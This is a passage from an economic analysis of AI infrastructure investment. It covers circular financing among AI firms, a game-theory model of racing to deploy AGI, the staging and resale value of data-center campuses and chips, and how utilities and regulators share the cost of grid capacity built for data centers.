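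These arrangements are common. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.2% of the investment AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Only 16.1% of the deals between AI firms also involved a supplier and its customer, but those deals made up 46.4% of the total value.

A supplier can have good reasons to invest in its customer. The customer secures scarce chips, and the supplier may understand the customer's prospects better than a bank does. But the investment also increases the supplier's exposure to that customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but it has exchanged chips that cost it $3 billion for a stake in the developer. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and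 the developer's future orders.

In the working paper's network analysis, one company's failure can spread through such connections, especially if a few companies are at the center of the network. Poor disclosure makes the danger hard to judge. The BIS warns that companies could pledge the same asset more than once.

### A catastrophe that every rival shares

If a company builds a campus that nobody needs, it and its investors bear most of the loss, but the harm from deploying an unsafe AI system could fall on everyone, including competitors that had waited. Tan studies the deployment decision in a model, first drafted in 2025 and revised in May 2026, in which two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can.

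In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole market. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, in which case the leader gains V. If it fails, each rival suffers a loss of D. The two payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the same expected loss, so setting them equal cancels it and leaves πV = I. Each rival is therefore willing to deploy first once V exceeds I/π, however large the catastrophe could be.

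Suppose deployment costs $40 billion and has an 80% chance of succeeding. The table shows the value of V at which deployment would begin under each of three rules.

| Rule | Threshold for V | If D is $500 billion | If D is $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy when leading is better than following | I/π | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Deploy when the leader expects a gain | [I + (1 − π)D]/π | $175 billion | $300 billion |
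| Deploy when the rivals together expect a gain | [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π | $300 billion | $550 billion |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region" because companies in it deploy even though they expect to lose money. If V is $100 billion and D is $500 billion, a company expects to lose $60 billion by leading and $100 billion by following. A larger catastrophe widens this range but doesn't change the point at which the race ends.

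The problem gets worse when a company believes it is the safer developer. If it thinks its own system has an 85% chance of succeeding and its rival's has 80%, deploying first seems to lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. With D at $500 billion, this belief adds $25 billion to the value the company sees in leading. Its threshold falls to about $18 billion, and falls further as D grows.

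Tan's result does not carry over directly to construction, because only shared losses cancel. A company that builds an unnecessary campus loses money that a rival without one keeps. If a crash in AI shares would cost both companies $20 billion regardless of which had built, that loss would not affect which position they preferred. The same reasoning could apply to reliability testing. If one developer's agents caused a serious accident in a hospital, regulators might restrict every developer's agents, including those of a company that had spent another year testing.

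The cancellation depends on the follower's payoff, which is calculated on the assumption that the rival deploys immediately and with the same chance of failure. If the rival also waited, neither company would suffer the loss, and both would be better off than in the race. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where waiting can preserve peace and a larger catastrophe does discourage a first strike.

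### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to delay unsafe deployment. One is a penalty that only the company that deploys has to pay, so it doesn't cancel out. In the model, a penalty of 2D, or $1 trillion when D is $500 billion, makes that company wait as long as would be best for both rivals together. Tan acknowledges that no company could post enough money to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still raise the threshold and could be large enough for accidents that society would survive.

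Developers would have to put up the money before deployment because it might be impossible to collect afterward. They would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The equation instead assumes they pay only if the system fails, so the 2D figure would not apply exactly to the proposed rule.

The other proposal is to share the winner's prize. If the follower receives a share S of the value of a successful deployment, the threshold becomes

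I/[π(1 − 2S)]

With the figures above and D at $500 billion, a share of about 42% raises the threshold to $300 billion, the level that is best for both rivals. An agreement called a windfall clause could require the winner to pay out part of its gains. In the ordinary AI market, common standards that make it easier to switch models could have a similar effect on the race to build, because a latecomer could still win customers.

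### When shared risk encourages restraint

In other models, greater shared risk can slow a race. In a RAND model that Tan discusses, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan objects that the rivals in this model are deciding whether to start a race, whereas the AGI race is already underway.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that has already started and still find that high risk encourages restraint. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an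 equilibrium.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they keep pace with safety. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the firms are jointly better off keeping pace once that risk exceeds 10% a year. Each may still be tempted to get ahead, so a risk just above 10% might not stop the race. A company that pauses can expect its rival to slow down too, because the rival also wants to avoid the disaster, whereas in Tan's comparison waiting only lets the rival deploy first.

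*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though they expect to lose. Consolidation, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit to restraint can help in some circumstances.

Restraint works only if rivals can see it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart development once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop.

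In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon expressed support. Rivals would struggle to check whether a developer had slowed down, because developers can keep their most capable models private for months. Rivals can see a new data center under construction, so an agreement to limit building would be easier to verify. But such an agreement would not stop companies from training or deploying better models in the data centers they already have.

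## Which spending can be reversed, resold or staged

A company that builds early to keep up with its rivals can still limit its potential losses by starting with the parts of a campus that someone else would buy and delaying the parts that lose value fastest. How much this helps depends on each part's residual value, which is what the owner can still get by selling or repurposing it when its first use ends.

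### The campus, part by part

| Part | Cost for 1 GW | Useful life | Other uses | Likely loss if AI demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Small | Unlimited for land, but permits can lapse | Farms, housing, industry | Low for land, high for permits |
| Grid connection | $2 billion | Decades | Any large electricity user on the same site | Low while power is scarce |
| Building and cooling | $11 billion | 7 to 40 years | Ordinary cloud computing | About half |
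| Computing equipment | $28 billion | 5 to 6 years in most accounts | Search, advertising, research | Half or more |

AI demand has grown throughout the boom, so nobody has yet measured these losses, and the last column gives rough judgments.

Land is the easiest part to resell. If a campus used a thousand acres at $100,000 an acre (both figures are invented), the land would cost $100 million, about a quarter of 1% of a $41 billion campus. The permits can matter more than the land. In July 2026, New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscalers' data centers for up to a year, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026). A pause like this probably raises the value of sites that already have permits, but only to buyers who want a data center.

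A grid connection cannot be moved, but it is valuable because the right to draw hundreds of megawatts is scarce. Kohli and colleagues report that projects built in 2022 took five years from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than three in 2008. Several cryptocurrency miners, including TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, have reused their connections by leasing powered buildings to AI companies. But AI demand is one reason connections are scarce, so if it fell everywhere, the queue would shorten and a finished connection would lose some of its value.

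The building lasts for decades but may not suit the next tenant. New generations of chips may need different power and cooling equipment, and a tenant may prefer a newer, cheaper building to renewing its lease. A remote training campus is also an imperfect substitute for an ordinary cloud site because, as Van Nieuwerburgh notes, operators can train models far from any city but often need a site near users to answer them quickly. SpaceX did find a tenant for Colossus 1 when the site no longer fitted its own plans, but computing capacity was very scarce at the time.

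### How fast chips lose value

Computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost and has the shortest life, so it accounts for most of the possible loss. Companies depreciate their servers, charging part of the cost against profit each year over an estimated useful life. For $27.3 billion of equipment, the yearly charge is $4.6 billion if that life is six years and $9.1 billion if it is three.

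*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet and CoreWeave generally depreciate their computing equipment over six years, Amazon over five or six, Meta over five to five and a half, and Microsoft over two to six. On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, which reduced its 2025 net income by $1.0 billion. Meta lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers the same day, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income.

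The investor Michael Burry accuses the hyperscalers of assuming their chips will last longer than they will, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' estimates reasonable. Two companies can plan to replace the same chip at different times, and a company that replaces it earlier should also expect a higher resale price. A company that overestimates how long its equipment will last eventually records a loss. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

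The chips keep working for years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. At one American research center, operators replaced 0.36% of their A100 chips a year and 0.82% of their newer H100s, though these rates are based on only six replacements in total.

What falls is the rent. Zeoli's figures for the H100 show how far, and how unsteadily.

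| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8.00 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

Spot prices, which customers pay to rent chips without a long contract, held steady into the autumn. In mid-October, actual deals for H100s averaged $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). H100 rents rose again in the last week of November.

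Falling rents make a chip's early years the most valuable. An H100 bought in the second half of 2023 cost about $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If it was rented out 70% of the time, it earned about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, all after running costs. Those earnings covered the purchase price in about 17 months. At a steady $2.35 an hour, it would have taken about 40 months.

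If AI demand disappointed and rent fell to $1.00 an hour, the owner would still run the chip, because power and space cost only about 40 cents. But even if the chip never broke down and stayed as busy as before, six years of rent would bring in about $22,000, a little over half of what the chip cost, and the owner would lose $18,000.

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. One reason is that the cost of computing is falling fast, so a competitor can buy the same capability for less each year.

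The effect on old chips depends on why the cost per task falls. If better software lets every chip do ten times as much work and the price of each task drops to a tenth, an hour on an old chip earns the same as before. But if a new chip does the work of ten old ones and rents for the price of two, the old chip's rent has to fall by 80% to compete.

Demand can also grow when a task becomes cheaper. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38% in the five months to March 2026, even though newer chips were already available. In late November, Nvidia's newer B200 had an implied rent of $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is roughly three and a half times the October price of an H100, so the H100 is still cheaper for any job that the B200 does less than about three and a half times as fast.

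Six years therefore looks like a fair estimate of how long a chip can earn more than it costs to run. It is a poor guide to what a chip would fetch in the bad case, because these prices all come from years when AI demand was growing. Even in those years, H100 rents fell by more than half in less than two years.

### Why resale values fall together

A chip owner whose problems are its own can sell to a competitor that is doing better. But if models turn out less reliable than builders expected, all the owners are affected at once, and the likely buyers have too many chips themselves, as in the BIS model of forced sales.

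Prices also fall further than demand does, because owners keep renting out installed chips at any price above the running cost, so supply barely shrinks. Suppose customers want 20% fewer hours at any given price, and a 10% price cut raises use by about 5%. The H100's hourly rent would have to fall 36%, from $2.75 to $1.76, before all the chips were busy again. After running costs, the owner would earn 42% less.

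Owners of AI hardware may be unable to sell it. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that owners rarely move a rack once it is installed, and that loan agreements forbid CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, to sell their AI servers in the ordinary course of business. Such an owner can resell computing time, but its worst alternative is to leave a powered rack switched off, and no customer will pay more than it would cost to produce the computing in-house. Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it, so a renewal price can depend heavily on one buyer.

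Buildings have a similar problem. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that hyperscalers with too much space might move work from leased buildings into their own, which would leave many landlords looking for tenants at once. Investors already treat these buildings as riskier than before. When the stock market falls 10%, shares of listed data center landlords now tend to fall about 10%, up from about 5% in the past.

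### Building the shell first

The different lives of these assets suggest an order for buying them. Suppose the 1 GW campus costs $13.7 billion for the shell (the building and power connection) and $27.3 billion for chips. The shell takes a year to build, after which the company learns whether the finished campus will be worth $70 billion or $20 billion, with equal probability. Installing the chips then takes no time. The discount rate is again 10%.

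If the company commits to both stages today, the plan is worth, in billions of dollars,

−13.7 + (½ × 70 + ½ × 20 − 27.3)/1.1 = 2.4

If it keeps the right to stop, it won't spend $27.3 billion on chips for a campus worth $20 billion. It sells the shell instead, and recovers half the cost, or $6.85 billion:

−13.7 + ½ × (70 − 27.3)/1.1 + ½ × 6.85/1.1 = 8.8

The company could also wait a year for the news and start the shell only if the news is good. The campus then opens two years from now, and the plan is worth

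½ × [−13.7/1.1 + (70 − 27.3)/1.21] = 11.4

Waiting is still the best of the three options if delay costs only interest, but the $11.4 billion shrinks quickly if customers go elsewhere in the meantime.

| Plan | Value today | Beats waiting if a year's delay destroys more than this share of good-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to shell and chips | $2.4 billion | 31% |
| Build the shell, and lose all of it if the news is bad | $5.7 billion | 20% |
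| Build the shell, and recover half of it if the news is bad | $8.8 billion | 9% |

A company that expects delay to cost it 15% of the good case's value should therefore start the shell now if it can recover half the shell's cost through resale, and wait if it can't. Resale value is also the least certain input. If many builders stop at the same time and each recovers only 10% of the shell's cost, staging is worth $6.3 billion and is better than waiting only if delay would cost more than about 18% of the good case's value.

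The order matters because the chips cost more than the building and lose value faster. A chip that sits idle for its first year misses the year in which it would earn the most rent, while an idle building mostly costs interest, about $1.4 billion a year on this shell.

### Paying for the right to leave

Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Meta is building this way. For 2026 and 2027, Meta wants as much capacity as it can get. For 2028 and later, it is building data centers and networks now and will decide about servers when it can judge its needs. Anthropic takes the same approach by leasing space early and choosing chips later.

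Meta also pays other investors to hold its buildings. It formed a joint venture for Hyperion, a campus of about 2 GW in Louisiana, with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and development will cost about $27 billion (Meta, 2025). That cost covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the servers, which are excluded from the deal.

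Meta has five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, and can leave all or part of the campus at each renewal. The venture then offers the vacated property for sale, and if the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. This residual value guarantee covers the first 16 years. It was a compromise between lenders, who wanted 20 years of dependable income, and Meta, which wanted to be free to leave.

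Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the arrangement costs more than $5 billion over the life of the venture's debt. The bonds pay 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh, puts the gap at 1.2 points. Some of that money pays for favorable accounting, since Meta records neither the later leases nor the guarantee as a debt. Van Nieuwerburgh considers this the main benefit to Meta, so the exit right alone must have cost less than $5 billion.

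In July, Meta (2026) announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, that will cost about $14 billion to develop. Short leases let Meta stop using the campus, but Meta also guarantees the campus's value at about $13 billion, an amount that declines over time, so it would bear most of any fall in value. If Meta left while the guarantee was still near $13 billion and the campus was worth $5 billion, it could owe up to $8 billion. Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for data centers was weak, which is also when it would owe the most under the guarantee.

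Renting computing time avoids this because the owner keeps the chips and the building. Anthropic can end some of its SpaceX contracts at 90 days' notice, but it pays well above the long-term price, and SpaceX can end them too.

| Right | Who sells it | What it costs | What the buyer still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a building every four years | Outside investors in a joint venture | At least one percentage point of extra interest at Hyperion | Most of the fall in the building's value |
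| Rent computing at short notice | A cloud company or another developer | Perhaps 20% to 50% above long-term prices | Losing the capacity when the owner wants it back |
| Add chips to a finished shell later | Nobody, so the builder bears the cost itself | Interest on an idle shell, and chips at the later price | A shortage of chips |

Many leases offer much less freedom. Meta's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from about $183 billion to $279 billion in three months, and some run for 30 years. BTW Media describes such contracts as turning uncertain supply into a scheduled option on capacity, though not a free one. But a lease without a right to cancel is an obligation, and signing it removes the option to wait just as buying the building would.

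Meta could also protect itself by selling computing capacity to outsiders. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the same call that the company was getting many offers at well above what it had paid. Those offers make overbuilding for 2027 look fairly safe today, but they reflect the current shortage and would probably disappear in a slump that left Meta with spare chips.

### Projects that stopped in 2026

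*There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* count of 47 large data center projects that had fallen through this year as of October. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein think only about 35% of planned facilities are feasible.

Christian gives several causes. Residents organized against some projects, while high interest rates and weak bond markets made others harder to finance. Some plans were poor from the start because AI developers, in their hurry for capacity, accepted high costs and checked less carefully. Other projects were merely late, including the outside capacity whose delay led to Microsoft's spending cut.

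None of these companies is known to have stopped because of new information about how reliable models would be. Unreliable models may contribute to the disappointing AI revenue that worries investors, but that link is indirect. The cancellations show that builders can stop, but they are weak evidence that builders follow the theory and stop because of what they learn about reliability.

The number of cancelled projects is also a poor measure of the money lost. A company has spent a small part of the budget if it gives up a site before ordering equipment, but a third if it stops after finishing the shell. A company that gives up a site early may even have planned several and expected to build on only one.

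### Milestones for reliability

To stop for the right reason, a builder has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify stopping. Meta says it will match later spending to the pace of AI adoption, which is sensible but vague. Zuckerberg came closer to a standard for reliability when he explained that coding agents succeeded first because programmers are willing to spend time making an agent work, whereas an agent for billions of people has to "just work".

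Here is one possible plan for the $41 billion campus, using the error rates and checking costs from the earlier examples.

| Stage | Cost | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and place in the grid queue | Small | None about reliability, only that others would want the site |
| Shell and power connection | $13.7 billion | Customers renew contracts for work they still check, and models handle longer tasks from companies' own workloads |
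| First fifth of the chips | $5.5 billion | In a field other than coding, errors on customers' own tasks fall below the rate at which checking stops paying |
| Remaining chips | $21.8 billion | Several banks, hospitals or similar customers have stopped checking most of the work, and insurers still cover them |

The third stage needs only a modest test, since about 90 representative tasks without a mistake would be enough for the customer described earlier, who loses $500 from an uncaught error. The last stage needs much longer tests. The builder should also look at what customers do, because a bank that has stopped checking the model's work is risking its own money on its judgment that the model is reliable. Rising benchmark scores alone should not trigger any stage.

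The builder should count better warnings about possible errors as progress too, even if the error rate stays the same, because they reduce the amount of checking needed. It should also confirm that customers are buying more computing in total, since a more reliable model needs fewer retries and may therefore use less computing per task.

Each milestone needs a date and a fallback. If the third stage has not arrived a year after the shell is ready, the company might sell the shell, lease it out, or install enough chips to serve programmers, who can already catch most mistakes with little effort.

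### What staging costs

Keeping the right to stop has costs. The table shows how large each cost alone would have to be to reduce the staged plan's value to $2.4 billion, the value of committing to everything at the start.

| Cost of staging | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| Chips are more expensive when the company orders them late | 52% more expensive |
| Building in phases makes the finished campus less valuable in the good case | 20% less valuable |
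| Chips arrive a year late, and the delay reduces the good-case value | 16% less valuable |
| The milestones sometimes point to the wrong outcome | Wrong 28% of the time |

Component prices have risen, though by much less than 52%. In April, Meta (2026) raised its forecast of this year's spending by $10 billion, or about 8%, mainly because it expected to pay more for components. A shortage is a greater danger than a high price. If reliability improves suddenly, builders with empty shells will all want chips at once, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips. A company can reduce this risk by paying for a chip reservation that it can cancel or resell, if a supplier will offer one.

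Phasing can also lose economies of scale. Chips that train one model together work best when they are close together and of the same kind. A campus that adds chips every year could end up with a mix of generations like the one that caused SpaceX trouble at Colossus 1. This matters less for serving customers, because each request needs only a small share of the chips.

The milestones have to be fairly accurate because continuing is easier to justify once the shell is built. At the start, the campus must be worth $41 billion to justify its cost. A year later, it only has to be worth more than about $34 billion, which is the $27.3 billion for chips plus the $6.85 billion from selling the shell. If the milestones are wrong more than 28% of the time, the test doesn't affect the decision, because the company would do best to install the chips even after bad news.

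Staging can also lose money when several moderate costs combine. If chips cost 20% more, the campus is worth 10% less in the good case and the milestones are right 80% of the time, staging loses about $0.75 billion. Each assumption is plausible, so a builder should not treat the $8.8 billion as the likely value of staging. Staging works best for a company that can reserve chips cheaply and expects clear evidence soon.

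A company that gives up its place in the grid queue, however, may wait years for another, so the first stage of the plan has no reliability condition. Holding a place costs little compared with building a campus, so many builders will sensibly hold more places than they intend to use, and the utility has to guess which builders will need the power.

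## Power plants, grids and who pays if demand falls short

A utility that builds for a new campus usually expects the power lines to last about 40 years and a gas-fired plant about 30. Chips last about six, so the campus would need five sets to use the gas plant for its whole life. Yet the utility and the chip buyer rely on the same uncertain forecast of how much work people will give to AI models. If the models are less useful than expected, the campus owner can write off its chips and leave, but someone has to keep paying for the plant and the lines. The plant and lines would then be stranded assets, which lose most of their value before anyone has recovered their cost.

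### From a connection request to a household's bill

A developer starts by asking the local utility to connect a site. The utility works out what new equipment the site would need and adds some of the requested power to its load forecast, an estimate of its customers' future electricity use. A regional grid operator uses the utilities' forecasts to plan transmission lines. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, including 30 GW from data centers, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). FERC regulates transmission between states.

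In some states, utilities build power plants themselves and charge customers for the cost plus a return. In others, independent companies build plants when they expect prices to cover the cost. The grid operator PJM also holds auctions in which it pays plants to be available in a future year, and it buys more capacity when it forecasts higher demand. Households can therefore pay for capacity meant for a data center before the data center opens. *AI for AI* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers expected in 2027 and 2028.

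The effect on bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to own and maintain, and a new campus would use 5 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, a continuous draw of about 570 MW.

| Situation | Yearly cost of the grid | Electricity delivered | Grid charge per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campus | $1.0 billion | 20 million MWh | $50 |
| Campus uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 25 million MWh | $40 |
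| Campus needs new equipment | $1.3 billion | 25 million MWh | $52 |
| Campus closes after the utility has built | $1.3 billion | 20 million MWh | $65 |

### Requests that never become data centers

If a developer asks three utilities for 1 GW each but plans to build only one 1 GW campus, the region's utilities may together prepare for 3 GW. FERC cites complaints that speculative and duplicate requests delay studies, distort forecasts and could shift costs to other customers.

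A utility can allow for duplicate requests by counting only part of what developers ask for, but this doesn't remove the risk that many projects fail together. Suppose ten developers each want 1 GW and each has a 50% chance of building. If their chances are independent, the utility will very probably need to supply between 3 and 7 GW. If all ten are waiting to see whether models become reliable, it may need to supply either 10 GW or nothing. Planning for the average of 5 GW works in the first case, but in the second it would leave the utility with 5 GW too much or too little.

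Requests for power can far exceed real demand, as they did at AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility. It stopped connecting new data centers in central Ohio because it could not keep up with requests. Regulators then approved new terms for data centers, which took effect in July 2025.

| Stage | Data center load |
|---|---|
| Requests before the new terms | 30 GW from 50 customers |
| Developers paid for a formal study | 13.0 GW at 36 sites |
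| AEP included in its September 2025 forecast | 11.1 GW |
| Developers signed contracts by February 2026 | 5.6 GW |

These figures come from Tomich's *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (2026), New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* and a forecast presentation by AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP (2025). For comparison, AEP Ohio's customers together have recently drawn between 8 and 10.5 GW at peak, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

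A study costs at most $100,000 per site, although developers must also control the land. Developers dropped requests for about 17 GW at this stage, apparently because many thought their place in the queue was worth less than that. Some may have moved their projects to other states instead of abandoning them.

AEP's forecast counted 85% of the 13.0 GW because the new terms make customers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. Ohio manufacturers say this treats speculative requests as guaranteed load and inflates the forecast by at least 3.3 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Their objection is reasonable, because customers can make the minimum payment without using the power, and a developer that has only paid for a study has not yet committed to that payment. Counting 85% of only the capacity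 in signed contracts gives 4.8 GW. More developers may still sign, because AEP did not expect the load in its forecast to start arriving until 2031.

### Why power companies may build too little

Even when demand is real, power companies may not build enough to meet it. *AI for AI* models a market based on Texas, in which data centers arrive at random and one investor, who owns all the power plants, decides how fast to add more. The investor can spend more to finish plants more often, but can't choose the day a plant opens because permits and supply chains cause delays.

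Let λ be the expected number of plants finished per year, and let Δv be the amount by which one more plant would change the value of the whole fleet. In the simplest version, effort costs λ²/2, so the investor chooses λ to maximize

λΔv − λ²/2

The best choice is λ = Δv if the next plant adds value, and zero if it does not.

Another plant may add no value for the investor even while demand is growing, because it lowers the price of all the electricity the investor sells. The model starts with 63 GW of supply and a price of $30 per MWh, which brings in $1.89 million an hour. With the paper's demand curves, another gigawatt would lower the price by about 66 cents per MWh and cut revenue to about $1.88 million an hour. The investor therefore builds mostly when supply is short and stops as supply catches up with demand. It stops building the most expensive plants, coal and large nuclear, first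 and continues building gas, solar, wind and small reactors for longer.

In the model, prices rise to about $46–49 over six years even though the investor builds at the most profitable pace. They average about $33 if construction continues at its recent pace. Much of the difference probably comes from the assumption that one investor owns every plant. A newcomer has more reason to build because it has no existing plants that would earn less when a new one lowers prices. The paper leaves competition between power companies to future work. Its construction costs are illustrative, and its six-year horizon covers only a small part of a plant's life.

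Power companies are responding slowly to rising demand. PJM's demand forecast for the year starting in mid-2028 rose by about 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for that year. Lead times for new gas turbines have reached five to seven years.

### What AEP Ohio's tariff guarantees

A developer that can reserve power for free holds a real option, and the utility's other customers bear the cost of keeping it open. A large-load tariff makes the developer pay for that option through minimum payments, deposits or exit fees. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets these terms for a new 1 GW campus:

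| Event | What the customer owes |
|---|---|
| It asks for a study | $100,000 |
| It cancels before service starts, or delays by more than a year | The full cost of what the utility has built for it |
| It uses less power than it reserved | Payment for at least 850 MW once the campus has finished ramping up |
| It has weak credit or too little cash | A guarantee or collateral worth half of all the minimum payments |
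| It wants to leave early | Three years of minimum payments, and no exit until five years after the ramp-up |

The contract covers a ramp-up of up to four years, followed by eight more years. At a hypothetical charge of $100,000 a year per megawatt, and with the slowest ramp-up the tariff allows, the campus owner would commit to paying about $922 million over 12 years and might have to post $461 million in collateral. The owner could first leave after nine years, but the exit fee would equal the three years of payments it still owed, so leaving then would save it nothing.

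In the earlier grid example, the campus would have paid $260 million a year. If it closes but keeps paying 85% of that, other customers pay about $54 per MWh instead of $65. The tariff protects them only until the 12-year contract ends. If the utility spreads the cost of a 40-year line evenly over its life, 70% of the cost remains at that point, and the risk of having to cover it shifts from the data center owner to the other customers.

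A developer that went bankrupt before paying anything would leave half of its promised payments uncovered. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not build power plants for its customers, so its tariff does little about a surplus of plants or higher auction prices.

Ohio's utility commission chose these terms over a rival settlement backed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, a manufacturers' group and others (PUCO, 2025). *Data Centers in Ohio* (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, 2026) argues that the rival plan would have shifted more costs to households. But an expert witness for the manufacturers testified that AEP's terms could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers" (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More*, 2025). The manufacturers could be right if minimum payments lead AEP to forecast too much load, but the remedy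 would be to keep the payments and base forecasts on expected use.

In April 2026, Ohio regulators let AEP Ohio set a minimum monthly charge for new data centers on top of the tariff (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026), and in August they ordered additional customer protections (Ford, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*, 2026). Texas regulators, by contrast, softened their proposed rules, dropping a non-refundable connection fee and giving developers longer to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). Ohio's experience suggests that Texas will have more trouble telling serious requests from speculative ones.

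### Flexible connections and on-site power

Utilities can also build less. They size the grid for a few extreme hours a year, so it has room to spare most of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimated that American grids could supply 76 GW of new load without new power plants if the new customers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%.

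A cut of 0.25% equals shutting down for 22 hours a year. At Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 billion for 1 GW of computing equipment, those idle hours would waste about $21 million, a small price for opening even a few months earlier. But the Duke estimate covers whole regions, and a campus may still need new local lines.

In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand while keeping the jobs within agreed performance limits. The test showed that the method works, but not that it works on a large campus, which has hundreds of thousands of chips. Data center owners can pause training more easily than they can interrupt service to customers. If models become reliable enough for hospitals to use without supervision, owners may be less willing to cut power use.

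A flexible connection reduces the amount of unneeded plants and lines a utility could be left with if the utility builds less because of it. If the customer accepts power cuts only until new lines and plants are ready, the arrangement just delays the risk.

On-site generation moves the cost of the plant to the data center owner or its power supplier, but the grid may still need to provide backup. AEP Ohio requires equipment that can instantly cut a customer's use by at least the amount its own generator was supplying. Without such a rule, the utility might have to build enough capacity to serve the whole campus. An owner that takes over the output of an existing plant leaves less electricity for everyone else.

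### Federal rules in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider standard rules for connecting large loads. In December, FERC ordered PJM, a regional grid operator, to write clear terms for data centers located at power plants. In 2026, FERC approved faster studies and a conditional service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, another regional grid, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026).

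On June 18, FERC told all six grid operators under its authority to justify their rules or propose changes. It suggested that PJM require applicants to pay a non-refundable fee, meet stricter conditions as a study advances, and disclose similar requests they have made for the same customer. It also proposed standard agreements that would make the customer responsible for the cost of grid upgrades built to serve it.

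FERC's powers are limited because it oversees transmission rates, while states decide how households and businesses share the costs. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

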